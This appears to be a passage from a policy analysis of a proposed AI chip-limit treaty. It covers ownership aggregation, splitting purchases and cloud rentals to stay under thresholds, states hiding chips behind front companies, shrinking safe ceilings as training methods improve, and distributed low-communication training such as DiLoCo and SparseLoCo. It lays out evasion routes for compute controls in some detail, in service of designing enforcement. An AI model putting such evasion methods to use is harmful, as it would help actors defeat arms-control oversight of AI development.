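An older rule, still in force, requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips anywhere outside the United States if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The department confirmed this in May 2026, and Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) advises exporters to find out who ultimately owns their customers. Many sellers of AI chips therefore already have to do the ownership checks that an anti-splitting rule would need, although they don't have to add up quantities.

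### Deciding who counts as one owner

Company law has several tests of control, which can give different answers for the same chips. Suppose three universities each own 12 H100s and are equal shareholders in a laboratory that owns another 12. If the laboratory's chips count towards a shareholder only when it has a majority of the shares, there are four separate holdings of 12 and no breach. If they count towards any shareholder with at least a quarter of the shares, each university has 24 and all three are over the limit. If each university counts the laboratory's chips in proportion to its shares, it has exactly 16.

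Shares are also easy to disguise, so inspectors would need evidence of how the firms operate. In another FinCEN ruling, *Currency Transaction Reporting Aggregation*, a bank asked about three businesses with the same main owner. He could sign for all their accounts, money from one covered shortfalls in another, and a single account paid the staff of all three. For chips, similar signs might be a shared team of technicians, one electricity contract, or one administrator account controlling the machines at every site.

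A limit based only on ownership would miss arrangements in which one company runs other people's chips. A thousand investors could each buy 16 H100s and hire the same firm to operate them. Each investor would be within the limit and the operator would own no chips, yet one group of engineers would control 16,000 of them. A treaty would have to count chips towards both their owner and whoever controls their use.

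### Counting holdings instead of purchases

Banks add up cash over a single day because they have to report payments, but an inspector needs to know how many chips someone has now, including any acquired years earlier. If a treaty limited purchases to 16 H100s a year, a laboratory could buy four every three months without breaking the rule. After four years it would have 64, enough to finish a prohibited run in six months.

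The register should therefore keep a running balance for each owner, adding purchases and subtracting only the chips that the owner has sold to a named buyer or destroyed with a certificate. This requires sellers to report second-hand sales too, and some of them may be small companies with no experience of export rules. Distributors could also report suspicious orders, as banks report suspicious transactions. Examples include a customer repeatedly ordering 15 chips or asking for one delivery to appear on several invoices.

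Inflation has lowered the real value of $10,000 since the Treasury chose that figure in the 1970s, so the cash rule now applies to payments that are smaller in real terms. A fixed chip limit, by contrast, becomes more permissive as training methods improve.

### When crossing the limit forces an owner to move chips

A cash report barely burdens an honest customer, but under Article V an owner who crosses the chip limit has to move the chips to a monitored facility. Strictly adding up each owner's chips is therefore much harsher than doing the same for cash. Suppose a health authority runs 40 hospitals, each with one eight-chip server that it uses separately to analyse scans. The total is 320 chips, 20 times the limit, so every hospital would lose its server even though nobody had split anything.

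Negotiators could attach different consequences to the two rules. An owner whose scattered sites add up to more than 16 chips would have to register them, while an owner who networked them into a cluster, or divided them to escape the limit, would have to move them. The health authority would then only have to register its 320 chips, but they would stay outside monitored facilities. If someone pooled them perfectly, they could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about five weeks. Inspectors could reduce this risk by visiting registered sites at short notice, because they would know the addresses.

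The seizures from lawful businesses in the United States are a reason to reserve heavy penalties for deliberate evasion. A small firm that buys 12 chips because a salesman mentioned paperwork above 16 is in a similar position to the restaurant owner in Iowa. Prosecutors seeking such penalties should have to show evidence of intent beyond a series of purchases just under the limit, such as a plan to train one model on all the chips, or companies that exist only to hold them.

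### Splitting rented computing time

Developers can rent chips from cloud companies instead of owning them. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) uses the term "compute structuring" for dividing a training run among several cloud providers so that each part stays below a reporting threshold. Ansari takes an example from a RAND study. The language model BLOOM took about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train, which a customer could in theory present as 58 separate jobs of 10²² FLOP.

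To produce one model, the 58 jobs would have to either exchange updates or run one after another, each starting from the weights the previous job saved. Running them one after another requires no special networking. With 16 H100s at a time, each job takes about a week and the whole series takes 14 months. If the customer changes provider after every job, each provider sees a short rental of a small server.

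Cloud companies already record who rents which chips and for how long, for billing. Ansari describes a proposal for them to keep a running total of each customer's use and raise a warning when it reaches a set fraction of a threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. One company's total would not reveal the 58 jobs, so the companies would have to share their figures or send them to a common register. Customers could still move to a country that did not take part. To catch the sequential version, the register would also have to keep adding up each customer's use for more than a year.

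Software that recognises training from power use and network traffic would not solve this. Ansari cites 95% accuracy in tests, but notes that accuracy falls when a customer spreads training across providers and that nobody has systematically tested the software against deliberate evasion. Chips on a company's own premises do not appear in cloud records.

### A state that hides its own chips

Banks make good informants because they are independent of their customers and face penalties if they fail to report. A government that hides chips may control everyone who is supposed to report on it. Suppose a defence ministry puts 16 H100s in each of a thousand front companies. A treaty that adds up chips by owner would treat all 16,000 as one holding. But the government keeps the company register, employs the customs officers and forwards the sales reports to the international agency, so it can leave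 out the front companies' purchases.

| Who holds the 1,000 caches | Are the chips added together? | Who could report the breach? |
|---|---|---|
| One company, in its own name | Yes | Sellers, from their invoices |
| One company, through 1,000 subsidiaries | Yes | Sellers, if they trace the parent |
| 1,000 unrelated firms | No | Nobody, because there is no breach |
| A ministry, through 1,000 front companies | Yes | Foreign sellers, for the first sale only |

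Foreign sellers are the closest equivalent to an independent bank. If they reported directly to the international agency, the ministry could not edit their figures, and the agency could look for groups of new companies that each bought 16 chips. A front company could still pass its chips to another buyer inside the country without the foreign seller knowing.

A state that makes its own chips doesn't need foreign sellers. ChinaTalk estimates that about half of the computing power installed in China comes from chips made by Chinese companies. Monitors in the factories could give the agency an independent record of the first sale, but the agency would have to track later sales inside the country using reports that the government could falsify. To check those reports, it would have to compare the chips that left the factories with the chips that owners had registered, which is the national balance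 that rules against splitting were supposed to make unnecessary.

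## The case that no chip count will hold for long

Site limits, national ceilings and rules against splitting are all based on a chip count that negotiators consider safe. Some critics doubt that any such count would stay safe for more than a few years. Others doubt that governments could enforce one without controlling much of the rest of computing.

### Governing AI by governing computing

In *Rethinking AI Governance*, Milton Mueller (2024) argues that what people call AI is a global system of computing devices, networks, data and software, and that its uses are too varied to separate from computing in general. To govern AI, he says, governments would need rules for data, controls on making and selling chips, governance of the internet, and regulation of cloud companies and software. He warns that such broad restrictions would harm free expression, competition and innovation. He also thinks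 that many current proposals are unworkable or would concentrate an extraordinary amount of power.

Supporters of chip limits have themselves proposed most of the measures on Mueller's list. The draft by Scher and colleagues would track chips and restrict research into training methods, and Ansari describes reports from cloud companies. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) suggests internet providers could look for traffic patterns typical of training spread over many sites.

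The best reply to Mueller is that large-scale AI still depends on unusual hardware. *What role can compute play in AI governance*, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, points out that data-centre AI chips are a tiny part of all chip production and quite different from the processor in a games console, so governments could count these chips and leave most computing alone. But this works only while dangerous models need a lot of specialised hardware, and better training methods reduce the amount they need.

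Mueller's *The Myth of AGI* raises a separate objection that doesn't depend on hardware. It attributes fears of artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human abilities across most tasks) to three related fallacies. If Mueller is right, a chip limit is unnecessary even if governments could enforce it perfectly.

### How better methods shrink a ceiling

Barnett, a co-author of the Scher draft, wants governments to keep the option of restraining AI. He warns that they could lose it as training methods improve. Suppose that each year developers need *g* times less computation to reach the same capability. The number of chips that could train a dangerous model in a given time then falls by the same factor:

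**safe ceiling after *t* years = starting ceiling ÷ gᵗ**

The earlier ceiling of 16,000 H100s was based on a year-long run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If *g* is 3, developers could get the same result a year later with 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 5,300 chips.

| Years after the agreement | Safe ceiling if g = 3 | Safe ceiling if g = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| 1 | 5,300 | 2,700 |
| 2 | 1,800 | 440 |
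| 3 | 590 | 74 |
| 4 | 200 | 12 |
| 5 | 66 | 2 |

At *g* = 6, the ceiling falls below a single cache of 16 within four years. It becomes useless for judging compliance much sooner. Unless the agency improved its records, the chance of a false alarm in the imaginary state would rise from 14% to 36% after one year at *g* = 3, or to 43% at *g* = 6.

A site limit shrinks in the same way but starts much lower. If 16 H100s is the most that is safe today, the safe number falls below one H100 after two and a half years at *g* = 3, or about a year and a half at *g* = 6. If the limit stays at 16, its safety margin disappears. 16 H100s now need two years for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. At *g* = 3, they could train an equally capable model in 27 days three years from now.

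### Estimates of the yearly gain

The result depends heavily on *g*, which researchers have struggled to measure. An earlier study led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI found a factor of about three a year for 2012 to 2023, counting only the main phase of training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six, also from a 2024 study. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5 from the length of the tasks that models can complete, but part of the calculation uses only two model families.

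Two estimates from December 2025 are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single capability scale using their scores on 38 tests. They then looked at families of models that one developer had trained in the same way with different amounts of computation. Within these families, capability rose by an average of 0.168 points each time computation grew by a factor of *e* (about 2.7). Among the most capable models, better methods added 0.297 points a year at a fixed amount of computation. The yearly saving is therefore:

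*g* = e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The first number comes from only 12 models in three of Meta's Llama families. Using one family at a time gives values from 4 to 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. At 1, the ceiling would never shrink, and at 50 it would fall from 16,000 to 320 in a year.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses a simpler method. For each level of test score, it tracks the least computation any model had used to reach that level, and measures how fast this record fell between 2023 and 2025. The median decline across levels was a factor of 16 per year, and a weighted average was about 60. The paper's final estimate, which also takes other evidence into account, is a factor of 20 per year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

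In the discussion below *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a reader called the method unreliable because its results for single levels varied so widely, from about 2 to about 30,000 times a year in the main analysis. The reader also suspected that two inefficient models were responsible for the high average. The author removed both and still got an average of 44 and a median of 16, and the reader conceded this point. Asked in effect to bet on one recent model, the reader predicted that within a year developers could match it with about 13 times less computation. The author had predicted 20 times, so they disagreed less about the likely number than about how much the method proved.

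Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter article giving its author's own view, gives a best guess of 10 for the rate, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. The table shows how long a ceiling of 16,000 chips would take to shrink to 16 at these rates.

| Source | Yearly factor (range) | Time for the ceiling to fall from 16,000 to 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 6 (1 to 50) | 3.9 years (1.8 years to never) |
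| Epoch AI | 10 (2 to 50) | 3 years (1.8 to 10 years) |
| MIRI | 20 (2 to 200) | 2.3 years (1.3 to 10 years) |

### Whether small caches gain as fast

These rates come from a period when developers were training ever larger models, and methods may improve more slowly for people with few chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes that help more as training runs get bigger. One was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, on which modern language models are based. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Epoch AI reports that in the experiments, the transformer needed 6.3 times less computation than the LSTM in a run of 10¹⁵ FLOP, but 26 times less in a run of 3 × 10¹⁶. If this pattern holds, a treaty that stopped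 runs from growing would also slow the gains. The evidence is thin, because the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP and the paper extrapolates its results to 10²³.

Better data may matter as much as better algorithms. Developers can train a small model on the output of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. In an early example cited by Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97% of the stronger model's capabilities with 3% of the computation. The MIRI estimate includes these savings because it measures how quickly others match a capability that somebody has already reached.

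The right value of *g* therefore depends on when a treaty takes effect. The catch-up rates of 16 to 60 may be realistic if governments act after someone has trained a dangerous model, but they are probably too high if governments act earlier, because the owners of hidden chips would have no such model to copy.

### When running a model is the danger

A treaty that comes too late has a worse problem, because people need far fewer chips to run a model than to train it. Barnett notes that developers may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train a leading model but can run it on a few. He puts the weights of the largest open models at about one terabyte, which would fit in the memory of a single legal cache. If a developer released the weights of a dangerous model, the owners of the thousand caches could run a thousand copies without pooling their chips. A site limit of 16 chips would not prevent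 this, nor would any national ceiling that allowed even one cache.

Barnett considers both the release of a dangerous model and improvements in training methods almost impossible to reverse. He thinks governments would find it difficult, but not quite impossible, to recover from losing track of existing chips or from advances in distributed training. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) also expect such advances to make training harder to detect and shut down, but they think export controls would still be useful.

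A state that expected a ban might also stockpile chips before signing, so the undeclared total could exceed the ceiling on the first day. Barnett adds that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, so governments might discover the limit only after passing it. He concludes that they should start tracking chips early. Mueller would presumably see this as another reason to doubt the whole approach.

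### Inspectors in universities and homes

Governments could keep lowering the limits as methods improved, but they would have to inspect owners with fewer and fewer chips. Barnett concedes that lower cluster limits would make tracking harder and more intrusive. Starting from 16 H100s and assuming *g* = 3, the site limit would fall to about five after one year. A hospital or university department with a single eight-chip server would then have to give it up or move it to a monitored hall. After four years the limit would be 0.2 H100s, which is equivalent to between 0.6 and two home computers by MIRI's comparison of an H100 with most consumer hardware.

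A national ceiling would end the exemption for small owners even if the rule that applies to them stayed the same. If the ceiling were 200 chips, the imaginary state could leave only 12 of its thousand caches undeclared. Its government would have to register the other 988 and choose which 12 owners to exempt.

Many supporters of chip controls take the risk to liberty seriously. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues warn that governing AI through computing power could create new risks for society. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up some beneficial uses of AI, might leak sensitive information through inspections and could create openings for authoritarian rule, although they think the present course carries a greater risk of such rule. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence recommends excluding small-scale computing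 from controls. This would protect homes and small laboratories, but an agreement with that exclusion could not keep lowering its limits as training methods improved.

Technical controls could replace some visits. Barnett proposes that new chips should work only if they can prove their location. But *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, an opinion article, objects to licensing schemes that would let a manufacturer or government decide how people may use chips they have bought.

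### Limits that a technical body can revise

Scher and colleagues expect the parties to change their thresholds after the agreement takes effect, which answers the complaint that a fixed number will become obsolete. The European Union's AI Act, which presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP pose systemic risk, has a weaker process for updating its threshold. Officials can change the figure but have no formula for doing so, according to Ansari, who cites a recommendation to raise it to 10²⁶. Raising the figure makes sense for a law meant to single out the largest models, since developers keep using more computation, but a treaty meant to keep a particular capability out of reach would have to lower its figure.

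Negotiators could write the reductions into the treaty, for example by dividing each limit by three every year unless the parties agreed otherwise. But if *g* were actually 6, the limits would be eight times too high after three years, and if it were 2, owners who posed no danger would have to give up chips.

Revising a limit works best inside declared facilities, where inspectors could immediately apply a lower limit on training runs. It also works fairly well for sites. If the site limit fell from 16 chips to 8, owners could count their chips and see whether they had to act, although the agency would have no register for notifying them. Revision helps much less with a national ceiling, because an agency that can't reliably measure 16,000 undeclared chips would gain little from a ceiling of 5,300.

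### Slowing the research

Restrictions on research would make both kinds of limit last longer because they reduce *g*. If they cut *g* from 3 to 1.5, a ceiling of 16,000 would take 17 years to shrink to 16, instead of a little over six. A site limit of 16 would take almost seven years to fall below one H100, instead of two and a half. By comparison, raising the starting ceiling to 32,000, if negotiators found that safe, would add less than eight months at *g* = 3.

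Barnett thinks governments would probably need such restrictions to restrain AI for more than a few months. He suggests tracking the researchers who could advance the field and interviewing them regularly, which may be feasible because there are currently few of them. It would be harder if they moved to uncooperative countries or worked in classified programmes, and much harder if AI systems could do the research. The restrictions would also extend government control from chips to ideas, the kind of expansion Mueller warns about.

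### What a few years would be worth

A count that eventually fails might still give governments time to prepare something better, but whether it lasts long enough depends on what they are preparing. Ansari cites an estimate that leading companies would take 18 months to four years to develop meters inside chips that record how much computation the owner does, and another four years to put them into wide use, for a total of five and a half to eight years. At *g* = 3, the ceiling would fall to 38 chips after five and a half years and to 2 after eight, so the meters could arrive too late to help with the smallest caches, and old chips would not have them anyway. Inspections of large data centres could start much sooner.

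Scher and colleagues want to delay superintelligence until it can be made safe, which could take decades. A chip count without research restrictions would be inadequate for that at almost any of the estimated rates. It would be more useful to governments that wanted a few years to improve their defences or negotiate a stricter treaty.

The argument from delay favours a national ceiling in one respect, because a ceiling of 16,000 chips can shrink for much longer than a site limit of 16 before it reaches a single chip. An agency could use those extra years only if its estimates of undeclared chips became more accurate as the ceiling fell. Barnett's proposal to limit direct sales to small buyers and have them rent computing time from large data centres would help, because fewer new chips would end up in places that nobody inspects. It would also help a site limit by reducing the number of small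 holdings the limit exempts, but universities and small firms would depend on cloud companies for their computing.

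## Can scattered chips train one model?

Each of the thousand caches in the imaginary state could complete a run of 10²² FLOP in a week. Whether they could complete a much larger run together depends on how much data they would have to exchange. Ordinary training methods require exchanging far more data than an internet connection can carry. Since 2023, researchers have reduced the traffic several hundredfold, and a few companies have used the new methods to train models over the internet.

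### Why ordinary training needs fast links

Developers usually split the work through data-parallel training, as in Epoch AI's example of 23 linked data centres. Each group of chips has a full copy of the model and uses its share of a batch of text to calculate a gradient, a list of suggested changes with one number for every weight. The groups have to exchange these full lists at every step, and none can continue until the exchange is complete.

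Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long this would take at 60 Mbit/s, a typical home upload speed. For a model of 671 billion weights, the size of DeepSeek-V3, one exchange would take about eight days. Training takes about 235,000 exchanges, so the run would last about 5,000 years.

Waiting for every cache also makes training fragile. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) cite Meta's training of its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, about as many chips as the thousand caches hold. The run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Meta could replace a broken chip with another in the same building, but this would be harder if the chips were spread across a thousand basements and back rooms.

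### DiLoCo step by step

DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, is a method that Google researchers published in 2023. It is the basis of most low-communication training, and it works in rounds:

1. Every group starts the round with the same shared weights.
2. Each group trains its own copy on its own data for a set number of steps, often 30 to 100, without contacting the others.
3. Each group subtracts its new weights from the shared weights it started with.
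4. The groups average these differences.
5. They use the average to update the shared weights, and every group replaces its copy with the result.

Suppose one of the shared weights is 0.500. After 30 local steps it is 0.480 in one group and 0.460 in another. It has fallen by an average of 0.030, so simple averaging would give a new shared weight of 0.470. DiLoCo's outer update also has momentum, meaning that it continues partly in the direction of earlier updates, so the new value might be 0.465. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues, 2025) reports that removing the momentum while training a model of 512 million weights noticeably raised its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 2.760 to 2.868.

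With 100 local steps per round, the groups of chips exchange data a hundredth as often as they would if they synchronized after every step. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) uses simulations to estimate the link speed needed to keep the chips computing at least half of the time.

| Model | Ordinary training | DiLoCo, 100 local steps | DiLoCo, 300 local steps |
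|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion weights | 104.8 Gbit/s | 1.4 Gbit/s | 0.5 Gbit/s |
| 405 billion weights | 126.5 Gbit/s | 2.0 Gbit/s | 0.7 Gbit/s |

Sites that trained a model in the ordinary way would need links several times faster than the 25 Gbit/s threshold in Article II of the draft agreement, so they would count as one cluster on connection speed alone. Sites using DiLoCo could stay far below that speed, and only the joint-use test would cover them.

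### Smaller updates and no waiting

DiLoCo makes exchanges less frequent, but each one is still as large as the model. In a later version, Streaming DiLoCo, the groups divide the weights into fragments and exchange them one at a time while they keep training. This spreads out the traffic, so a slower link is enough.

Developers can also compress the updates by storing each number in fewer bits (quantisation) or sending only the largest changes (sparsification). With error feedback, each group saves the changes it did not send and adds them to its next update so they are not lost. Sarfi and colleagues combined all three techniques with DiLoCo's local steps in SparseLoCo. They tested it on the model of 512 million weights, with eight groups and 15 local steps per round. The total traffic in the table is the size of one update multiplied by the number of exchanges.

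| Method | Size of one update | Exchanges | Total sent by each group | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.02 GB | 2,445 | 2,500 GB | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo | 512 MB | 163 | 84 GB | 2.76 |
| SparseLoCo, sending 3.1% of changes | 17.2 MB | 163 | 2.8 GB | 2.70 |
| SparseLoCo, sending 0.8% of changes | 5.45 MB | 163 | 0.9 GB | 2.79 |

Sarfi and colleagues cut the traffic almost 900-fold by sending 3.1% of the changes, and got nearly the same loss as with ordinary training. Their model was tiny by current standards, but the method later worked for a model 140 times larger.

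Streaming DiLoCo and SparseLoCo still have to wait for slow groups of chips. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a central synchroniser. It collects whatever updates have arrived, gives more influence to groups that have processed more data, and sends back new shared weights. If a group breaks down, the others keep training, and it can rejoin later with the current weights.

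Douillard and colleagues at Google simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year. In one large group, the chips did useful work 58% of the time, even though the system could continue with fewer chips after a failure. Split into eight independent groups, they did useful work 88% of the time. The researchers also trained real models of up to 9 billion weights on eight groups and got results comparable to ordinary training. In another test, they mixed two generations of Google's chips, and the slowest group ran at least 18% behind the fastest. The resulting model was about as good as when every group waited for the rest. These methods would suit an owner with caches of different ages and unreliable connections. But the experiments used at most thousands of real chips, and the million-chip simulation covered only failures, not the traffic between distant sites.

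### The traffic for 72 billion weights

The largest model in the public runs discussed here is Covenant-72B, which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained with SparseLoCo. It has 72 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, a full exchange would be:

72 × 10⁹ × 2 bytes = 144 GB

A group with a 100 Mbit/s connection would need 3.2 hours to send that much. Instead, each group sent 64 of every 4,096 changes. Each change took 14 bits, two for its size and 12 for its position in the list:

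72 × 10⁹ × (64 ÷ 4,096) × 14 bits ÷ 8 ≈ 2 GB

The same connection can send 2 GB in about 160 seconds. Lidin and colleagues describe the compression as more than 146-fold, which is correct relative to 32-bit numbers, but it is 73-fold relative to the 16-bit numbers in the first calculation.

Each group also has to download every other group's update. With 20 groups, that is 19 updates, or about 37 GB, which takes ten minutes at 500 Mbit/s. Lidin and colleagues report that the whole exchange took only 70 seconds on average, over links of at most 500 Mbit/s down and 110 Mbit/s up. That is hard to reconcile with the size of the updates, since the upload alone would take over two minutes at 110 Mbit/s. But the groups trained for 20 minutes between exchanges, so even if each exchange took 12 minutes, the chips would still have been training 62% of the time, instead of the reported 94.5%.

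Downloading would matter much more with a thousand groups, because each would have to download 999 updates. That is almost 2,000 GB, which would take nearly nine hours at 500 Mbit/s. A central server could combine the updates first and send out one result. But each group selects its own 1.6% of changes, so a thousand combined updates could affect nearly every weight and would compress less well. The groups could also exchange updates less often. Epoch AI reports that the original DiLoCo experiments used up to 500 local steps with only a small loss in performance. These are ordinary engineering problems, but the 160-second figure doesn't account for them.

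### What the public runs achieved

The table lists four public runs. Tokens are the words or parts of words in the training text. The FLOP figures use the standard approximation of six operations per weight per token.

| Run | Participants | Weights | Tokens | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Up to 14 groups of 8 H100s | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² |
| Consilience (2025) | Approved participants only | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ |
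| Covenant-72B (2026) | Up to 20 groups of at least 8 B200s | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 330 machines, each with part of the model | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² |

All four are above the draft agreement's monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP. None reaches the prohibited 10²⁴ FLOP, although Covenant-72B is at almost half that. The groups in INTELLECT-1 had eight H100s each, half the draft's site limit. NVIDIA's B200 is a little over twice as fast as an H100, so a group of eight B200s is equivalent to about 18 H100s, just over the limit. Holdings of roughly the size that the draft exempts have therefore already been combined to train models that it would regulate.

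A large run does not guarantee a good model. When Lidin and colleagues tested a version of Consilience on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, it got 24.2% right, about what guessing would get with four options per question. Covenant-72B got 67.1%, slightly better than two models of similar size trained in conventional data centres, LLM360 K2 (65.5%) and Meta's LLaMA-2-70B (65.6%). On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, Covenant-72B scored 80.6%, below K2 (82.9%) and LLaMA-2 (84.3%). Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not controlled, because the models had different training data. LLaMA-2 also dates from 2023, so matching it does not make a model competitive in 2026.

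The efficiency claims warrant some caution because the companies behind these runs want to attract participants to their networks. But Covenant AI has released its model, so anyone can repeat the quality tests.

The settings that Lidin and colleagues published make it possible to check how fast the chips worked. In each 20-minute round, a group processed 30 batches of 192 passages, each 2,048 tokens long, or about 11.8 million tokens. At six operations per weight for each token, its speed was:

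11.8 × 10⁶ × 6 × 72 × 10⁹ ÷ 1,200 s ≈ 4.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s

Under the assumptions used for the thousand caches, 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, 18 H100-equivalents would run at about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, more than four times as fast as Covenant's groups actually ran. At Covenant's speed, 20 groups would take almost five months for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, instead of about one month. According to Lidin and colleagues' figures, the internet links explain little of this gap, because the exchanges took only 5.5% of the time. Most of the shortfall arose inside the groups, where better engineering could reduce it.

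In one respect, public projects have a harder task than a government with its own caches. Covenant-72B was open to anyone, and at least 70 participants contributed at different times. The organisers had to test whether each update improved the model, in case somebody sent a useless or copied one. A government that controlled every cache could skip these tests and would not have to worry about participants leaving without notice.

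### A thousandfold gap to the frontier

The largest training runs of 2025 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly a thousand times as much as Covenant-72B. Epoch AI estimates that the computation in the largest decentralised runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold a year for frontier runs. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

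Epoch AI considers training at frontier scale over the internet technically feasible, but it does not expect this before 2030 because it doubts that organisers can recruit enough chips. It estimates, by comparison with volunteer computing and cryptocurrency networks, that the largest decentralised networks could grow between 30-fold and 3,000-fold. The two 2026 runs in the table do not show continued rapid growth, since neither exceeds the range of 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ FLOP that Epoch AI estimated for the largest earlier runs. But a few months are too short to tell whether the trend has ended, and larger runs may be under way.

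Epoch AI expects recruitment, not bandwidth, to limit public projects. A government with 16,000 hidden H100s would not need to recruit anyone, so the gap between public projects and the frontier is weak evidence that it would fail.

### Losses that grow with the number of groups

Chips in separate groups can be busy all the time and still produce a worse model than the same chips in one place. Between exchanges, each group adjusts its own copy of the model to fit its own data, so the copies diverge, and averaging them loses some of what each group gained. Charles and colleagues measured this effect by training models of different sizes on the same amount of data, using both ordinary training and DiLoCo. The table gives the change in loss relative to ordinary training.

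| Weights | 2 groups | 4 groups | 8 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not reported |

With two groups, the larger models did slightly better than with ordinary training, which Charles and colleagues had not expected. With more groups, the loss rises, but it rises less for larger models.

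Even a 1% penalty matters, because loss falls very slowly as computation increases. In the same experiments, quadrupling the computation for ordinary training reduced the loss by only about 6%, so making up for a 1% penalty takes over a fifth more computation. From these results, Epoch AI estimates that going from one group to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the computation, so eight groups have to do 1.5 times as much computation as one group to get an equally good model. If the penalty keeps growing at the same rate, 10,000 groups would have to do six times as much.

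This gives a rough value for the pooling efficiency in the formula for a national ceiling. The table applies Epoch AI's rate to caches of 16 H100s, using the same assumptions about chip speed as before and not counting the time the exchanges take.

| Caches | Work needed compared with one site | Pooling efficiency | Time to match a single-site run of 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 2 years |
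| 8 | 1.5 times | 67% | 4.5 months |
| 20 | 1.8 times | 56% | 2 months |
| 100 | 2.5 times | 41% | 18 days |
| 1,000 | 3.8 times | 26% | 2.8 days |

At this rate, an owner who doubles the number of caches still gets about 75% more useful computation. Even if the chips ran as slowly as those in the Covenant-72B groups, a thousand caches could match a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days. In a year at the faster speed, they could match a single-site run of about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a quarter the size of the largest runs in 2025.

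The rows below the one for eight caches are extrapolations. The true losses might be smaller, because the penalty shrinks for larger models and a thousand caches would presumably train a large one. Sarfi and colleagues also found that SparseLoCo kept its advantage over DiLoCo as they increased the number of groups to 32.

There are also reasons to expect larger losses. According to a formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to their results, the best batch size only doubles when the number of groups grows eightfold. Each group then has a quarter as much text to process per step, but its updates are as large as before, so it spends a larger share of its time exchanging them. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Even with an error that large, a thousand caches could still complete a prohibited run within weeks. That conclusion would be wrong if the method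 failed completely with hundreds of groups, which nobody has ruled out.

The draft agreement limits the number of operations, not the quality of the model. A thousand caches that stopped training at 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model only as good as one trained at a single site with about 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP. A fixed limit is therefore somewhat stricter for scattered chips than for a data centre.

### A full copy at every site

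In DiLoCo and SparseLoCo, every group has to hold the whole model, so the memory limit in Article II restricts what the caches can train. A common rule of thumb for training is 16 bytes per weight, which covers the weights, the gradient and the running averages that the training method keeps. With the permitted 1,280 GB, a cache could then train a model of at most:

1,280 × 10⁹ ÷ 16 = 80 billion weights

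A model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would need more than eight times the permitted memory. Covenant-72B would only just fit. Its participants had somewhat more memory than the limit allows, and every round they still had to move some of their data off the chips and back again.

The size of a model also affects how much computation is worth using to train it. Charles and colleagues used 20 tokens of training text per weight, a widely used estimate of the most efficient ratio. For 80 billion weights, that means 1.6 trillion tokens and about 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP, a little below the draft's prohibited level. Training on more text brings diminishing returns. Charles and colleagues found that DiLoCo still worked with 16 times the usual amount of text, although only on much smaller models. Training a model of 80 billion weights on that much text per weight would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Using 5 × 10²⁶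 FLOP on the same model would require about a thousand trillion tokens, or 13,000 per weight. The memory limit is therefore a serious obstacle to runs at the frontier of 2025, but it hardly affects a run of 10²⁴ FLOP.

Developers can avoid the limit by splitting the model between sites. In pipeline-parallel training, each machine holds a few of the model's layers, passes its intermediate results to the machine with the next layers, and later receives corrections from that machine. Avraham and colleagues trained Pluralis-8B this way, dividing the model into seven stages with many machines working on each. They compressed the traffic between stages about a hundredfold, so participants needed only a 200 Mbit/s connection. The run took 40 days and processed 63% as much text per unit of computing capacity as a conventional H100 cluster would have. Its loss stayed close to that of a comparison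 run in one place, although participants joined 669 times and left 607 times.

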